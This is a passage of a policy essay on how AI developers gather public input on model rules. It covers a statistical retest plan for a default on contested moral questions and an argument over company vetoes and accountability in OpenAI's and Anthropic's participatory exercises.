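| Retest | New questions, new users, and a check that the model still answers factual questions directly |

The case for N as the default depends on the difference between 83% and 63%, which is about 21 points before rounding. The margin of error is about 18 points, so N probably has broader acceptance, but its advantage could be small. The report should say this so that readers don't think the default was a clear choice. The 100 users also judged only one question, so the developer needs to try other topics, such as assisted dying or the use of animals in research, before writing a rule for all contested moral questions.

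The developer can start the retest by showing the proposed rule to the same 100 users, along with responses that follow it, and asking whether this is what they meant. It then trains a trial version of the model and gives it 50 new moral questions, once with the setting off and once with it on. The model passes if it gives the right kind of response to at least 45 questions in each condition. A model that gets 95% of such questions right has a 96% chance of reaching 45 in a given condition, while one that gets only 80% right has about a 5% chance.

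The model should also answer 20 factual questions, such as whether the moon landing was faked, without surveying opinions. Even one failure would be a reason to investigate. Finally, 200 new users compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and the developer reports the results separately for people who prefer direct answers and people who prefer a survey of opinions. If fewer than 70% of those who prefer direct answers accept the new default, the developer should reconsider it.

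The developer should write down these thresholds before seeing the results, name the person who will decide, and set a date to revisit the question. If the change fails, the report will show whether people disliked the rule or the model didn't follow it.

### Who decides

In every exercise described here, the company chose what to ask and kept the power to reject the answers. OpenAI selected the prompts and responses, used its own model to interpret the rules, and had its staff review the proposals. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had more influence over the agenda because they could write statements, but researchers decided which were irrelevant and how many to keep. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes how Claude's constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions first, then those of businesses that build on Claude, then users' requests.

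Critics can reasonably object that this lets a company claim public support without giving up any control. A developer that asks only about tone will never hear that users object to how it stores their conversations. It can also adopt the proposals it already liked and describe the others as premature.

Companies can reply that preference votes can't settle questions of safety, law or harm to other people. A dose can be dangerous even if most participants prefer the answer that recommends it. Users can say in a survey that they want tailored political messages, but they weren't asked to represent the interests of the people who would receive them. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged responses in isolation, for example rating erotica without considering children's safety. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a response can better satisfy the public's criteria while conflicting with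 safety or intellectual freedom.

This is a good argument for allowing some vetoes, but not for letting the company alone decide when they apply. Some of the considerations in OpenAI's review, such as product changes already under way, have little to do with safety or law. A company may also earn more from one answer than from another. A quick vote can't settle a question about harm, but members of the public can help settle it if they have time to hear evidence from experts and the people affected. OpenAI itself says that more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert input.

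A company could keep its veto and still be much more accountable for it. It could let participants add questions, and publish every proposal with its level of support, the decision and the reason. When it refuses a proposal on safety grounds, it could describe the evidence that would change its mind, and let an outside reviewer see any details too dangerous to publish. When it refuses for business reasons, it should say so. People could then check whether the company mostly rejects dangerous proposals or inconvenient ones.

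On the meat question, both D and N are legal and neither endangers anyone. The best reason to overrule the 60 is that a model which gives the same moral opinion to hundreds of millions of people could shift public debate, which also affects people who never use it. This concern is serious, but the size of the effect is an empirical question. A developer that refuses D on these grounds should say so openly and measure whether users' views move towards the model's.
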